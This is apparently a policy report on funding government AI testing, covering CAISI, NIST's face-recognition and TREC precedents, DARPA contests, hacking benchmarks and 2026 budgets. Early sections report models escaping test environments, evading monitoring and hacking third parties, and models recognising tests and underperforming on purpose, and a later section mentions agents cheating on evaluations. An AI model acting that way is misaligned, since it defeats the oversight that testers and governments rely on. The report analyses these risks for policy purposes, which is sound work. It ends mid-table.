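For hacking and loss of control, the events of 2026 are a good answer. Besides the Hugging Face break-in, Taylor cited disclosures that systems from Anthropic and Meta had hacked third parties during testing. Cantwell and Rounds wrote that companies and researchers were examining "tens of thousands of incidents" in which models escaped their test environments, evaded monitoring or did other unexpected things. That figure counts cases under examination and gives little indication of how serious they were. It is also not direct evidence about biological weapons, where the case still rests on what experts think a model could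 do.

Requiring proof of the risk before funding a test is circular, because a test is how one would demonstrate the risk. But that argument would justify testing for any imaginable danger. It supports paying for initial biology tests, and later funding should depend on what the testers find.

The incidents also weaken the advocates' case slightly, since some of the damage happened during tests. A model could escape from a government laboratory too while the laboratory is trying to bring out its best hacking skills, so part of any new budget would have to be spent on containment.

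### False assurance

A more serious objection is that a weak test may be worse than none. Suppose officials think there is a 20 percent chance that a new model could give serious help with a weapon. Their test catches 60 percent of dangerous models and never flags a safe one. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.80), or about 9 percent. Now suppose the model can recognise the test and hide what it can do, so that the test catches only 10 percent of dangerous models. After a pass, the chance that the model is dangerous is still about 18 percent. Officials who still believe the test catches 60 percent may drop safeguards they would have kept without any test.

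There are good reasons to fear that real tests resemble the second one. One is evaluation awareness, as Axios's *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* says that outside evaluators, including CAISI, lack the time and access they need for rigorous testing.

Advocates reply that this is an argument for better tests, and money would pay for more staff to do some of the work. IFP noted that elicitation takes a lot of experimenting, and that evaluators must read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to check whether it failed because of a flawed question. But a larger budget does not oblige developers to grant access, or ensure that models keep reasoning in words people can read, which IAPS considered important for catching a model that underperforms on purpose. IAPS warned that competition might push developers towards designs that abandon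 readable reasoning.

A better reply is that the tests can serve as alarms. If a model does help a tester with a dangerous task, that result is informative even if the test is poor at catching other models, but a pass should count for little until the testers know how often their tests miss dangerous capabilities. This answers the objection in principle, but a developer with a launch date will want to present a pass as a clearance, and a government that has spent $84 million on testing may find it hard to announce that a good result proves little.

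### What attackers could learn

Published tests might also help the wrong people. A criminal can learn which model to use from a report that one is unusually good at finding software flaws, and could treat a detailed set of tasks as a list of things to try. The usual reply is to publish the overall result and withhold the tasks. Attackers can experiment with a publicly available model anyway, while a bank or a hospital may rely on the published warning. Not everyone in Washington accepts that security requires withholding all findings. In June 2026 Senator Budd's office (2026) released a letter in which the Republican senator raised reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings.

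Withholding the tasks makes errors harder to find. Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) makes this criticism of the classified cyber benchmark that Trump ordered in June, on the grounds that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes federally funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory as assessors, since they have staff with security clearances and do not depend on developers for money. They could catch technical mistakes that the NSA misses. But they already work under contract for the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA, and the public still could not check the results.

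## The case that commercial measurement prepares for risk testing

Some people who worry about catastrophic capabilities are still glad to see governments testing ordinary products, because they expect to need the same laboratory later. Their argument has three premises:

1. Much of what a risk test requires is general-purpose. A government needs staff who understand models, statistics that separate real differences from noise, secure computers to run the tests on, and agreements that give it access to the models.
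2. Buyers want product tests even in quiet years, when few people are worried about AI, so their demand keeps the laboratory going.
3. When concern rises, the government can turn the laboratory towards danger much faster than it could build a new one.

The second premise matters because idle experts are expensive. IFP put the full cost of a technical employee at CAISI at about $350,000 a year, so a team of 20 would cost about $7 million a year before computing costs. An official would struggle to justify spending that on a team waiting for a danger that might not appear for five years. If the team spends those years measuring how well models write code, the public gets something for its $35 million whether or not the danger appears.

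Some equipment also takes too long to buy in an emergency. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* gives highly secure computing as an example and recommends starting before the centre needs its full capacity.

### Infrastructure that governments can reuse

*Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) gives perhaps the clearest version of the argument. Whittlestone was at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and Clark at Anthropic. They wanted governments to build measurement infrastructure that "can be reused for different purposes", and to train public employees who could also advise other departments. They suggested starting with small pilot projects, such as developing better ways to assess commercially important kinds of computer vision, to build the skills for more ambitious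 work. A government that tracked AI research this way might, for example, notice rapid progress in hacking and spend more on defence.

Clark returned to the theme in issue 446 of his newsletter, Import AI, writing that measuring a property of AI helps people "figure out how to wire that measurement into governance". FAS's *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a single laboratory to work on measurement science, the benchmarks behind international standards, and security risks.

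Whittlestone and Clark did not want to leave measurement to the market, because they predicted that if governments did nothing, companies would pay for measurement that served "narrow commercial interests". They expected governments to test what any customer could buy, so they did not ask for special access to models.

CAISI's agreements went much further. In March 2026 NIST said they included access to models before release, and waivers of developers' terms of service so that testers could try to break the safeguards. But commercial demand probably did not produce this access, because NIST's mandate for CAISI puts the agreements in the same task as the national-security tests. The centre may well have sought the access for risk testing, and the access then helped it measure ordinary performance too.

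### Face recognition from 2000 to 2019

The best precedent for the argument is NIST's work on face recognition. In 2000 the commercial products were new, and government agencies kept asking how good they were. The Defense Department's counterdrug technology office organised a test with two other sponsors, and Patrick Grother of NIST supplied the software tools. Blackburn, Bone and Phillips (2000) reported in *FRVT 2000 Evaluation Report* that vendors compared each of 13,872 images with all the others, making over 192 million comparisons. Blackburn and colleagues warned readers not to treat the results as a "Buyer's Guide", because a system's accuracy depended on the kind of photograph, but they expected readers to use the data when deciding which systems to try.

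NIST helped run a larger test in 2002 in response to the USA PATRIOT Act and a border security law. Ten companies took part, and the test used 121,589 images of 37,437 people. According to NIST, researchers looked at demographic factors for the first time and found that the systems recognised men more easily than women and older people more easily than younger ones.

Grother (2004) then returned to the archived data in *Face Recognition Vendor Test 2002 Supplemental Report*. The photographs came from visa applications made in Mexico, and the records included the applicants' birthplaces. Over 98 percent of the images were of people born in Mexico, but 639 of the applicants were Chinese. Seven of the eight systems he examined recognised the Chinese applicants more accurately than the population as a whole. He wrote that nobody had publicly documented the effect of ethnicity systematically on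 a large scale, and called for tests on other populations.

Fifteen years later, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, ran 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The algorithms give each pair of photographs a similarity score and declare a match if the score reaches a threshold. A false negative is a failure to match two photographs of the same person, and a false positive is a match between photographs of different people. Most operators use one threshold for everyone, so if photographs of different people score higher in some groups, those groups will have more false positives.

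False positive rates often varied between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. For example, if a system wrongly accepted 1 impostor in 10,000 from one group, a hundredfold difference would mean accepting 1 in 100 from another. With good-quality photographs from immigration applications, the rates were highest for West African, East African and East Asian people and lowest for Eastern Europeans, though several algorithms developed in China did well on East Asian faces. Women had two to five times as many false positives as men. False negative rates varied less, usually by a factor of less than 3. Some of the most accurate algorithms for searching a database showed no detectable differences in false positives, so the differences were not inevitable.

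NIST could not have quickly studied demographic differences in face recognition without its earlier testing work. It needed four large government collections of photographs, with records of age, sex and either race or country of birth. It needed companies willing to submit algorithms and let it publish the scores, which they were already doing for the ordinary accuracy tests. It also needed people who knew how to compare groups. Grother and colleagues complained that most academic studies set the false positive rate equal for every group before comparing false negatives, which hides the differences in false positives that turned out to matter most. Grother's own verification figures in 2004 had used a 1 percent false match rate for both populations. Experience with routine tests probably helped the laboratory choose a better comparison for the later study.

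Earlier public work also helped outsiders warn of problems. Whittlestone and Clark point out that *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study of how commercial systems performed on people of different sexes and skin types, built on a dataset and methods from NIST. Grother and colleagues cited MIT's research on gender classification among their reasons for the 2019 study, although they stressed that recognising a person and classifying their sex are different tasks.

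The experience also carried over to AI more generally. Elham Tabassi, who wrote *Face Recognition Vendor Test 2002* with Phillips, Grother and colleagues, became AISI's chief technology officer in February 2024, as NIST announced in *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*.

This is good evidence for the first premise. The third looks weaker, because NIST had the data, the staff and a warning in 2004 but began regular reports on demographic differences only in 2017, using smaller sets of photographs. Grother and colleagues noted that even then, developers who entered the tests mainly wanted to reduce false negatives overall. NIST could measure the harm, but others had to decide what to do about it, and nobody had formally specified how large a difference between groups was tolerable in any use of biometrics.

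### Who paid for the tests

The precedent fits the second premise imperfectly, because ordinary commercial demand did not keep the laboratory open. The early tests mainly served government agencies concerned with drugs, crime and borders. The sponsors in 2002 included the FBI, the State Department and the Transportation Security Administration. According to NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) 2002*, the tests were meant to help government and law enforcement agencies decide where and how to use the technology. Companies also gained from the results.

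A government can use its own purchases to create a market for safety evidence. Taylor cites FIPS 140, a federal standard for cryptographic products. NIST has tested products against it since 1995. He argues that this created a market for trustworthy products, and he wants federal agencies to demand similar evidence from AI suppliers.

Crash testing is a less favourable comparison. Car buyers now consult the ratings, but testing in the United States arose from law and public duty. Congress required federal safety standards in 1966, amid public anger about road deaths, and in 1972 told the government to inform consumers how well cars protected people in crashes. The government published its first comparative crash test results in 1979. For decades the American ratings covered only people inside the car and not pedestrians, who had no part in the sale.

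Businesses led the way in inspecting steam boilers. According to *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025), more than 20 German entrepreneurs founded an inspection and insurance association after a boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865. It became the first TÜV, part of an inspection system that now extends to vehicles. But a boiler's owner has an obvious reason to pay an inspector, since an explosion could destroy the building, while the developer of a model that helps a stranger make a pathogen may lose much less.

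The entrepreneurs also acted only after an explosion, which seems to be common. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* concludes that other fields built credible independent evaluation over decades, usually in response to market failures and crises.

### Who can order the change

A laboratory cannot move into risk testing just because its staff want to. Whittlestone and Clark worried that a government might fund a measurement body that "doesn't quite connect to the right parts of government". They advised tying the first projects to the needs of particular officials.

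CAISI's experience in 2026 suggests that an agency can test for dangerous capabilities and still have little influence on decisions. CAISI was already running such tests, so it had made part of the technical change from commercial measurement to risk testing. But Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI was only peripherally involved when the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. CAISI seems to have tested one of the models days before it went offline, but the results apparently had little influence, and nobody in the federal government or at the developers had a legal duty to consider them.

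The money might be easier to find than the authority. IFP says NIST has about $1.1 billion for its laboratories' core work, and that its leaders have considerable discretion over roughly 70 percent of it. Raising CAISI's budget from $15 million to the $84 million IFP recommends would take about 9 percent of that flexible part. Commerce officials could also draw on a separate fund for one-off expenses, and other agencies could pay CAISI to run tests for them. So the executive branch could increase CAISI's funding considerably without waiting for Congress, if it were willing to take money from other work.

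Its willingness may depend on which department houses the laboratory. Transformer reports that some lawmakers have considered moving CAISI out of the Commerce Department, whose mission to promote growth could conflict with safety. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law and AI, told Transformer that a frightening event might create sudden interest in "beefing up CAISI". That would fit the third premise, but a budget increase after people had been hurt would come too late to protect them.

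### Dangers that ordinary tests do not record

Authority and money are still not enough if the existing tests produce no data on the danger. Face recognition was unusually convenient because every ordinary accuracy test produced the scores that NIST needed, and the photographs came with demographic records. To find the harm, researchers had to sort the scores by group, at a much larger scale than before.

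Records of ordinary tests may also reveal some risks from AI agents. When CAISI studied agents that cheat on standardized evaluations, it found the evidence in how they went about the tests. A laboratory that keeps full records of its programming tests could search them again for deception or attempts to bypass restrictions, much as Grother searched the visa photographs.

Weapons are a harder case. Reanalysing a record of 500 programming problems will not show whether a novice could grow a virus with the model's help, because the record contains no biology. Scale AI, a company that has worked with the American centre on evaluation methods since February 2025, says general benchmarks show that a model is powerful but not whether it can help an adversary make a pathogen or attack a power grid. The point seems right, though Scale AI has an interest in making it because it sells specialised tests.

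Even in hacking, where product tests and danger tests overlap most, new material can be expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, built from serious unpublished flaws. A single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. A test with 50 of them would cost $2.5 million to $5 million, not including the cost of running models on it. An AI company told Canal that its model could find new flaws on its own, which might save the money but would mean searching other people's systems.

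The general-purpose parts of a laboratory still help in these cases. Good statistics and secure computers would make a biology test better and quicker to run. But they are a smaller share of the work than they were in face recognition, and a government that waits for an alarm will still have to find biologists and design the experiment.

### What would confirm or refute the argument

The argument is hard to judge by counting publications or staff, because a laboratory may grow for other reasons. Lane suggests that anyone evaluating AI standards should measure before and after the change and look for a comparison group. The same approach would work here, with UK AISI as the comparison, though an imperfect one because it has focused on frontier risks from the start.

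These observations would support the argument:

- Within months of an alarm, people whom a government hired to run product benchmarks are running useful danger tests, sooner than a new team could.
- Developers let testers use an access agreement made for product testing to look for dangerous capabilities, without months of new negotiations.
- Researchers find further dangerous behaviour in records that they originally collected to compare products.

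These would count against it:

- After an alarm, an agency with a large benchmarking team still has to hire most of its risk testers and build most of its tests from scratch.
- Officials who are free to move money and staff to risk testing leave them where they are.
- A laboratory finds a warning in its own data, and years pass before it can investigate properly.

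## Whether public benchmarks speed up AI: TREC and DARPA

Some people worry that government tests can speed up AI as well as measure it. A government that publishes a set of tasks and a way of scoring them gives developers a target, and they may get better at those tasks sooner than they otherwise would. Public money meant for measuring AI would then also pay for faster AI development, including abilities that nobody wanted sooner.

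NIST can hardly dismiss the idea that public benchmarks speed up AI, because it has advertised this effect as a benefit. In a slide presentation, *Using Challenge Problems to Drive Technology*, the agency quotes IBM's view that taking part in a NIST evaluation helped improve IBM's products. The worry is that evaluations of hacking could likewise help improve AI systems' ability to hack.

### The speech contests of 1987 and 1988

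In the 1960s John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, helped end most American funding for machine translation and speech recognition. He compared the appeal of speech recognition to that of schemes to turn water into gasoline, and complained that researchers' elaborate systems produced no clear knowledge. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) describes how DARPA found a way to resume funding this research. In 1985 Allen Sears, a programme manager with a small budget, proposed that researchers compete for the best score. Charles Wayne, who had just arrived from the NSA, organised the first contest in 1987.

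The procedure became known as the common task method, and it usually goes like this:

1. The sponsor chooses a problem and reduces it to a task that a computer can score, such as writing down the words in a recording.
2. Every team gets the same practice data, with the correct answers.
3. A neutral referee holds back separate test data. In DARPA's speech and language programmes this was NIST.
4. The teams run their systems on the unseen data, and the referee scores them all with one metric, such as the share of words they got right.
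5. The teams meet, explain what they did and go home to improve their systems for the next round. A good score may bring more funding.

Two systems entered in 1987. Carnegie Mellon University's used rules written by people, while BBN Technologies' used a statistical model that estimated from recordings which words were most likely. BBN's system won narrowly that year and clearly the next, in a larger field. John Makhoul, who helped build it, told Koch and Peterson that linguists had derided such models as "dumb engineering". The results settled an argument that years of debate had not, even though the score was crude and ignored which words mattered to the meaning.

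### Why the method works

Mark Liberman, a linguist at the University of Pennsylvania and formerly of Bell Labs, thinks the method succeeded partly because it reassured funders. They could see from a chart whether their money was buying progress, which answered Pierce's complaint. Church and Hestness go further in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* (2019), arguing that no other kind of programme could have got funding in America at the time.

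DARPA's testing also changed how researchers worked. By Liberman's account, people who had objected to being tested twice a year were soon testing themselves every hour. They made a small change, kept it if the score rose, and tried another. He found that error rates typically fall by a fixed percentage each year until they approach a limit set by the task and the data. If a system gets 40 percent of words wrong and its error rate falls by a tenth each year, it will get about 14 percent wrong after ten years, even without a breakthrough. Some groups valued the contests enough to join without DARPA funding, so the agency got more research than it paid for.

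Donoho (2023), a statistician at Stanford, argues in *Data Science at the Singularity* that progress becomes very fast when researchers combine contests with shared data and code, because anyone can then rerun the winning program and try to improve it. Some DARPA contests let teams keep their methods secret, so the losers might not learn how the winner had won. Donoho thinks the combination of contests and sharing explains AI's recent rapid progress better than deep learning does.

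DARPA later applied a similar idea to driving, with a race instead of a dataset. In March 2004 it offered $1 million for a vehicle that could cross 142 miles of the Mojave Desert without a driver, and the best entrant covered less than eight miles. In October 2005, with the prize doubled, five vehicles completed a 132-mile course. Google later hired people from the winning teams to start its self-driving car project.

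It is hard to say how much of this progress the contests caused. AAAI, an association of AI researchers, published a summary of Liberman and Wayne's own history that credits the common task method, but also years of generous funding, larger collections of speech and text, and faster computers. DARPA also chose tasks that it thought researchers could achieve, so they would probably have solved some of them without the contests. The driving races are better evidence in one respect, because computers did not improve much in the nineteen months between them. But the teams in the second race could learn from the 2004 race, and they were competing for a bigger prize.

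A contest may work mainly by attracting money. Elham Tabassi, the NIST researcher who became AISI's chief technology officer, told Koch and Peterson that technology advances when "the money start pouring in", which is more likely if there is a clear market and a well-defined challenge. If she is right, a benchmark for a skill that nobody wants to buy should speed up progress much less.

### TREC and the price of a search engine

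The best attempt to quantify the benefits concerns the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which NIST has run since 1992. TREC began when Wayne asked Donna Harman, a NIST researcher, to build a large collection of documents for a DARPA programme on searching text. Harman suggested sharing the collection with everyone and holding a workshop to compare results. The first TREC collection had about 750,000 documents, while the largest in common use until then had about 12,000.

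A TREC collection also contains a set of queries and people's judgments of which documents are relevant to each one. Teams run their search systems on the queries, and the organisers use the judgments to score the results. Participants sign a form agreeing not to advertise how they did, which may help explain why they have been unusually willing to discuss their failures.

NIST hired RTI International, a research institute, to work out whether TREC had been worth the money. For *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program* (2010), Rowe, Wood and colleagues surveyed search researchers. They received 404 responses and used the 93 from people who said they worked for American organisations. They had hoped to ask what researchers would have spent without TREC, but people they interviewed found this too hard to answer. Some said they would have done different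 research altogether.

The survey used a bidding game, asking whether TREC had contributed at least a certain amount to the respondent's organisation, then raising the amount after a yes and lowering it after a no. The opening amount depended on how many researchers the organisation had and how long it had used TREC. For a company with ten search researchers and five years' use, it would have been about $4.7 million, followed by $6.1 million after a yes or $2.8 million after a no.

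The answers added up to $105 million in benefits between 1991 and 2009, or $153 million after the researchers extrapolated to organisations that had not replied. The costs were about $30 million. The researchers discounted both benefits and costs by 7 percent a year, because money is worth more the sooner it arrives, and found a return of $3.35 to $5.07 for every dollar spent.

There are several reasons to think this is too high. RTI recruited respondents through the mailing lists of TREC and a professional society, and 91 of the 93 had used TREC's collections. People who see $4.7 million first may settle on a higher value than people who start from $1 million, as Rowe and colleagues acknowledge. They also assumed that without NIST nobody would ever have set up anything similar, although their own interviews suggested that another government agency might eventually have done so.

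However, the ratio leaves out people who only used search engines, who may have gained the most. To gauge these benefits, the survey asked researchers to imagine searching the web of 1999 on a 1999 computer with a 2009 search engine. On average, they thought they would find what they needed 215 percent faster than with a 1999 search engine, and they credited TREC with 32 percent of the improvement. Rowe and colleagues calculated that without TREC, Americans would have spent up to 3.15 billion more hours searching over the decade.

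The 32 percent figure is the respondents' collective guess, and no experiment has tested it. The speed gain is also unclear, because 215 percent faster should mean finding things in about a third of the time, but Rowe and colleagues explain it as about half. Google's chief economist, Hal Varian, told RTI that TREC had less influence on web search from the early 2000s, when its collections failed to keep up with the size of those that search companies were using. That period covers most of the decade the respondents were asked about. Rowe and colleagues cautiously left the web search figures out of their calculation of TREC's return.

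It is reasonable to conclude that TREC paid for itself, but not to rely on the exact ratio. The ratio also measures value to researchers rather than time saved, so it is compatible with good search engines arriving a month or five years earlier.

Two smaller pieces of evidence are more relevant to speed. Researchers tested successive versions of their search system on the same 1992 collection and found that its results improved by 20 to 25 percent a year, so the gains did not come from easier tests. Varian recalled that Eric Brewer, a professor at Berkeley, based the Inktomi search engine on a formula from a TREC paper. Brewer might have found another formula, but here a public evaluation seems to have led directly to a product.

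### What researchers stopped working on

Koch and Peterson think benchmarks also narrowed the field. In the 1990s researchers compared many kinds of model, and accuracy was not their journals' only standard. Papers often included a learning curve, a graph of accuracy against the number of training examples, which gave researchers a reason to design systems that needed less data.

In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won the ImageNet contest, in which programs label photographs, with an error rate more than ten percentage points below any rival's. Its design was close to that of a network from 1989, but it had 60 million adjustable parameters instead of 10,000. Research on neural networks then grew very quickly, while the number of papers on other methods stayed roughly level. Koch and Peterson argue that if a researcher's career depends on getting the top score, the safest plan is to make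 a small change to the current winner. For most of the decade after AlexNet, researchers did this by making the networks bigger.

A later version of their work, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, describes how benchmarks and deep learning reinforced each other. Benchmarks rewarded accuracy, and large networks were the most accurate. These networks were also hard to explain, which made it harder to judge them by anything but accuracy. Iranmanesh (2026) adds that people easily overlook what a dominant measure leaves out because the field seems to be doing well.

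If Koch and Peterson are right, the worry about acceleration is more serious, because benchmarks helped AI become more capable faster than researchers learned to understand it, and people would want that understanding before trusting a powerful system. Donoho disagrees about deep learning and argues that other methods would have improved just as much with the same investment. But he agrees that AlexNet's victory decided which method got the attention, so both accounts give a single contest a large influence over what came next.

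### When the task is hacking

The common task method works for a dangerous capability only if someone wants a high score. Many people want one for hacking, since companies that sell tools for finding software flaws need models that can find them, and so do criminals. A high score for helping novices make pathogens would attract very few customers, so market demand for that capability should be weaker.

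Hacking tasks also make good training material. A tester can check an exploit by running it and seeing whether it breaks in. A developer can use the same check for reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. So if an institute publishes 500 hacking tasks with automatic checks, developers can train models on all of them.

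*The LLM Mirage* (2026) calls for detailed tests of this kind, covering abilities such as finding flaws in large codebases and writing working exploits. It suggests building some of them on the Juliet Test Suite, a public collection of deliberately flawed programs. The tests are meant to give officials a firmer basis for controls on AI, but anyone could practise on tests built from public material. *CyberDualEval* (2026), a benchmark released in November, describes misuse as unlikely but concedes that malicious users could practise in its test environments. Its licence allows only lawful, authorised safety research, which may deter a university or a large company but probably not a criminal.

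*CyberDualEval*'s scoring rule may matter more. It rewards a model for helping with legitimate security work and for refusing requests that would help an attacker. Training for a high score should make a model better at telling the two kinds of request apart, which most people would welcome. But the tasks would still be useful to someone who ignored the scoring rule and trained a model to complete them all.

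Developers learn much less from sequestered tests. If an institute keeps its 500 tasks secret and tells the developer only how many the model solved, there are 501 possible results, so the developer learns at most about nine bits of information, as much as nine yes-or-no answers could give. The developer can learn more by submitting many versions of the model, so the institute should also limit how often it gives out scores.

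NIST always withheld the test recordings, but speech recognition still improved rapidly because teams had plenty of similar recordings to practise on. Withholding the test mainly keeps the scores reliable. An institute that wants to avoid speeding up AI's progress at hacking would have to keep its practice tasks private as well, but then fewer outsiders could check whether the test is any good.

Some developers already use a mixture of public and private tests. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on a coding model from Meta, divides its biology and chemistry tests into public tests, private tests of skills with both good and bad uses, and private tests that correspond directly to work on harmful agents or stand-ins for them. The public tests include general questions about scientific papers and multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge. This division seems sensible,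 because a multiple-choice question can show that a model knows something without teaching anyone a laboratory procedure.

Even if evaluators keep their tasks private, the techniques they develop to elicit a model's capabilities can make AI systems more capable. If better instructions and specialised tools double the number of break-ins a model achieves, the tester has learned about the danger but has also built a better hacking system. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) identifies some research on dangerous capabilities as a common interest among rivals, but warns that methods for eliciting more dangerous abilities could be too sensitive to share. Governments that cooperate on testing therefore need to decide how to handle elicitation methods as well as test questions.

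### Private laboratories and their own targets

The usual reply is that governments no longer have this much influence. Kenneth Church, who once ran language research at Baidu, told Koch and Peterson that "NIST no longer matters." Koch and Peterson report that the US government spent more than $6 billion on AI research in 2022, while Google, Microsoft and Meta spent at least $20 billion. Industry and elite universities produce most of the benchmarks that researchers use, and a company that can write thousands of private programming exercises has little need for NIST's.

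TREC's history supports this reply, since web companies moved ahead once their own collections were larger than anything NIST could offer. The demand for private hacking tests built from unpublished flaws, described earlier, also supports it. If a government published another set of hacking tasks, the leading laboratories would probably gain very little.

But a benchmark can become a target without a rich sponsor. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, a book by the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, describes technology executives quoting their scores on MMLU to shareholders. Academics compiled MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, and companies adopted it because everyone else was using it. Companies have more reason to advertise a score from NIST, a neutral government laboratory, than one from a competitor. The generative AI evaluations NIST runs today, and the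 platform it launched in July 2026, could become targets in the same way.

Effects on developers other than the leading companies also matter. NIST points out that TREC reaches many more people than take part in it, and 44 of the 93 American respondents to RTI's survey had used TREC's collections for tasks that TREC never studied. In AI, free tasks are most useful to those who cannot afford to make their own, such as a developer that is some months behind the leaders and plans to publish its model's weights. A public hacking benchmark might help the world's tenth-best model catch up even if it did nothing for the best one.

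The worry that public benchmarks speed up AI is weakest for general product benchmarks, because companies already have plenty of targets. It is stronger for public collections of realistic hacking tasks, especially those with automatic checks. In biology, companies have less commercial reason to pursue high scores, but also less reason to have made the material themselves, so a detailed public set could add meaningfully to what a malicious user can find.

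A benchmark that speeds up AI may still be worth having if it gives defenders enough extra warning. They would probably benefit if it brought a hacking skill forward by two weeks but let them notice it three months earlier than they otherwise would have, but not if those figures were reversed. Neither Donoho nor Koch and Peterson estimate such figures, and RTI's survey provides no method for estimating them for AI.

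If measurement drives progress, that is also a reason to measure more of the qualities that the market undervalues. When journals printed learning curves, researchers built systems that learned from less data. A government could similarly run contests to explain what a model is doing or to make it harder to hijack. The main difficulty is finding a good score. DARPA could count the words a system got right, but nobody has an equally simple way to measure how well people understand a model.

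## How much money there is and where it goes

The four views disagree about what public money should fund. Published budgets show roughly how it is spent, although they are clearer about which agencies get the money than about which tests those agencies run.

### NIST's AI money in 2026

Congress gave NIST $1.85 billion for fiscal year 2026, which ran from October 2025 to September 2026. This was $690 million more than the year before, but most of the increase went to earmarks, projects that members of Congress choose for particular recipients. Funding for NIST's own research fell by $13.25 million, to $843.9 million, according to *NIST Budget Update*, a March presentation to the agency's advisers (Gates and Szakal, 2026).

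Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes the AI figures from the explanatory statement that accompanied the spending act. Lawmakers wanted "no less than" $55 million to go to NIST's AI research and measurement science, and "up to" $10 million to expand this work through CAISI. They therefore set a minimum for general AI measurement but none for CAISI, the frontier-model centre.

NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* gives slightly different figures: $51.0 million for AI in 2025, $56.0 million for AI in 2026, and $11 million for the centre's existing budget. IFP's plan for expanding the centre started from $15 million, higher than either official figure. On the official figures, the centre gets a little under a fifth of NIST's AI money.

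NIST's budget tables do not break down the other four-fifths, about $45 million. NIST says its AI work drives "consistency in the measurement of AI system performance, reliability, and security" through guidelines, benchmarks and standards.

NIST has not always spent its AI money promptly. In 2025 it committed only $38.2 million of the $51.0 million it received, and it expected to commit $70.0 million in 2026, including leftover money. It had 81 AI positions in 2025 but only 67 full-time equivalents, a measure that counts two half-time employees as one. Slow hiring may therefore have limited the work as much as lack of money did. President Trump did not sign the 2026 funding into law until 23 January (House Appropriations Committee Republicans, *Advancing American Strength*, 2026), nearly four months into the fiscal year, and in late March the executive branch was still reviewing NIST's plan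 for spending it.

The government spends far more on using AI than on measuring it. In July 2026 it pledged $5 billion to promote AI in science, according to *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026). That is nearly 90 times NIST's AI budget for the year. The pledge helps fund the Genesis Mission, a White House programme that NIST joined in August through its centres for AI in manufacturing and critical infrastructure (NIST, 2026).

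### The request for 2027

For 2027, the White House asked Congress for $73.0 million for AI at NIST. The extra money would go to the centre, raising its budget to $27 million. Gates and Szakal put the figure at $28 million in June, probably because they included an inflation adjustment of about $1 million.

NIST would spend $11 million of the increase on rapid tests of American and foreign systems for performance, vulnerabilities and threats to national security. The other $5 million would pay for research and published evaluations, "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values". NIST said the increase would let it publish eight reports on frontier models in 2027 instead of four, and twelve in 2029 instead of five. These targets looked optimistic by August, when Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its results, as ABC News reported.

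The request partly supports the view that commerce is the priority. NIST introduced the increase as a way to speed up innovation, spread American AI abroad and secure "marketplace dominance". But the work it listed includes testing for cyber, chemical and biological threats. The increase could fund either purpose, and NIST did not say how it would divide the money.

The White House also wanted to cut NIST's total budget by more than half, to $853.9 million. AI was the only programme it proposed to expand. Fundamental and applied metrology would lose $52.9 million, more than three times what the centre would gain. So if Congress granted the whole request, NIST would have less money for measurement science overall.

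Congress had not settled NIST's fiscal 2027 budget by early December 2026. The House's version gave NIST $1.3 billion. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its bills on 12 November, and Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* lists $1.1 billion for NIST, with no separate figure for AI. Agencies were running on temporary funding set to expire on 11 December, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

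A separate bill would give the centre a permanent basis in law and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously in June, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. An authorisation only permits spending, so appropriators would still have to provide the money each year. Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, withdrew an amendment to raise the figure to $100 million, conceding that nobody could yet say exactly how much the centre needed.

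### Britain's budget

Britain's frontier-model institute, UK AISI, has its own budget. In October 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, or DSIT (2025), published plans to give it £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million a year after that until 2029/30. DSIT described the £60 million as enough "to maintain current operations". Over the same period it planned to raise spending on the National Measurement System, which supports the country's measurement laboratories, from £130 million a year to £145 million.

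In October 2026, after security incidents during tests at OpenAI and Anthropic, the government changed course and announced a further £120 million for UK AISI. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* gives no years for this money. If the government spreads it evenly over the three financial years from 2027/28, UK AISI will have £100 million a year, or £90 million if the spending starts a year earlier. The government also promised £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect and track biological threats rather than test whether AI models create them.

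At the October 2026 exchange rate, £60 million was about $80 million, eight times the American centre's $10 million. The gap is much wider per person, at more than a dollar a year in Britain and about three cents in the United States.

### Which tests the money buys

The table sorts these sums by the five kinds of test: performance, interoperability, conformity, dangerous capability and propensity. The American amounts are for fiscal years and the British ones for years starting in April. The classification is based on what each body does, because neither government divides its budget this way.

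| Programme and year | Amount | What it pays for | Kinds of test | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
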